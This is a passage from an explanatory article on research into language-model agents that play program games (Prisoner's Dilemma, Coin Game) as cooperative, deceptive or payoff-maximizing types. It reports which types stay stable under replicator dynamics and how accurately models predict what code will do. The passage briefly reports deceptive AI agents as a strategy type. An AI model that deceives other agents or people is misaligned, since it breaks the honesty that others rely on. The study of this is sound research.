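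Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then ran replicator dynamics on the average payoffs between the three types of agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable. They also tested the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid and a player loses 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of their colour. In this game, the payoff maximizers took over from every starting mixture. The results may differ because a cooperative policy is harder to write for the Coin Game than for the Prisoner's Dilemma, where tit for tat is simple.

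The competition is between instructions rather than individual programs, and it again has no mutation. An agent with cooperative instructions can write a better program when its opponent changes, which no FairBot or CliqueBot can do. So the stability of the cooperative type does not show that any particular cooperative program would survive.

In the same study, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how well language models predict what a program will do. They gave the models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated game and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84% of the time when all the names in the code were scrambled. Models released since then are much more capable, so these figures are out of date. But the tested models made significantly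 more mistakes with programs that used random numbers, which is a problem for Grounded FairBot and other cooperators that randomize.
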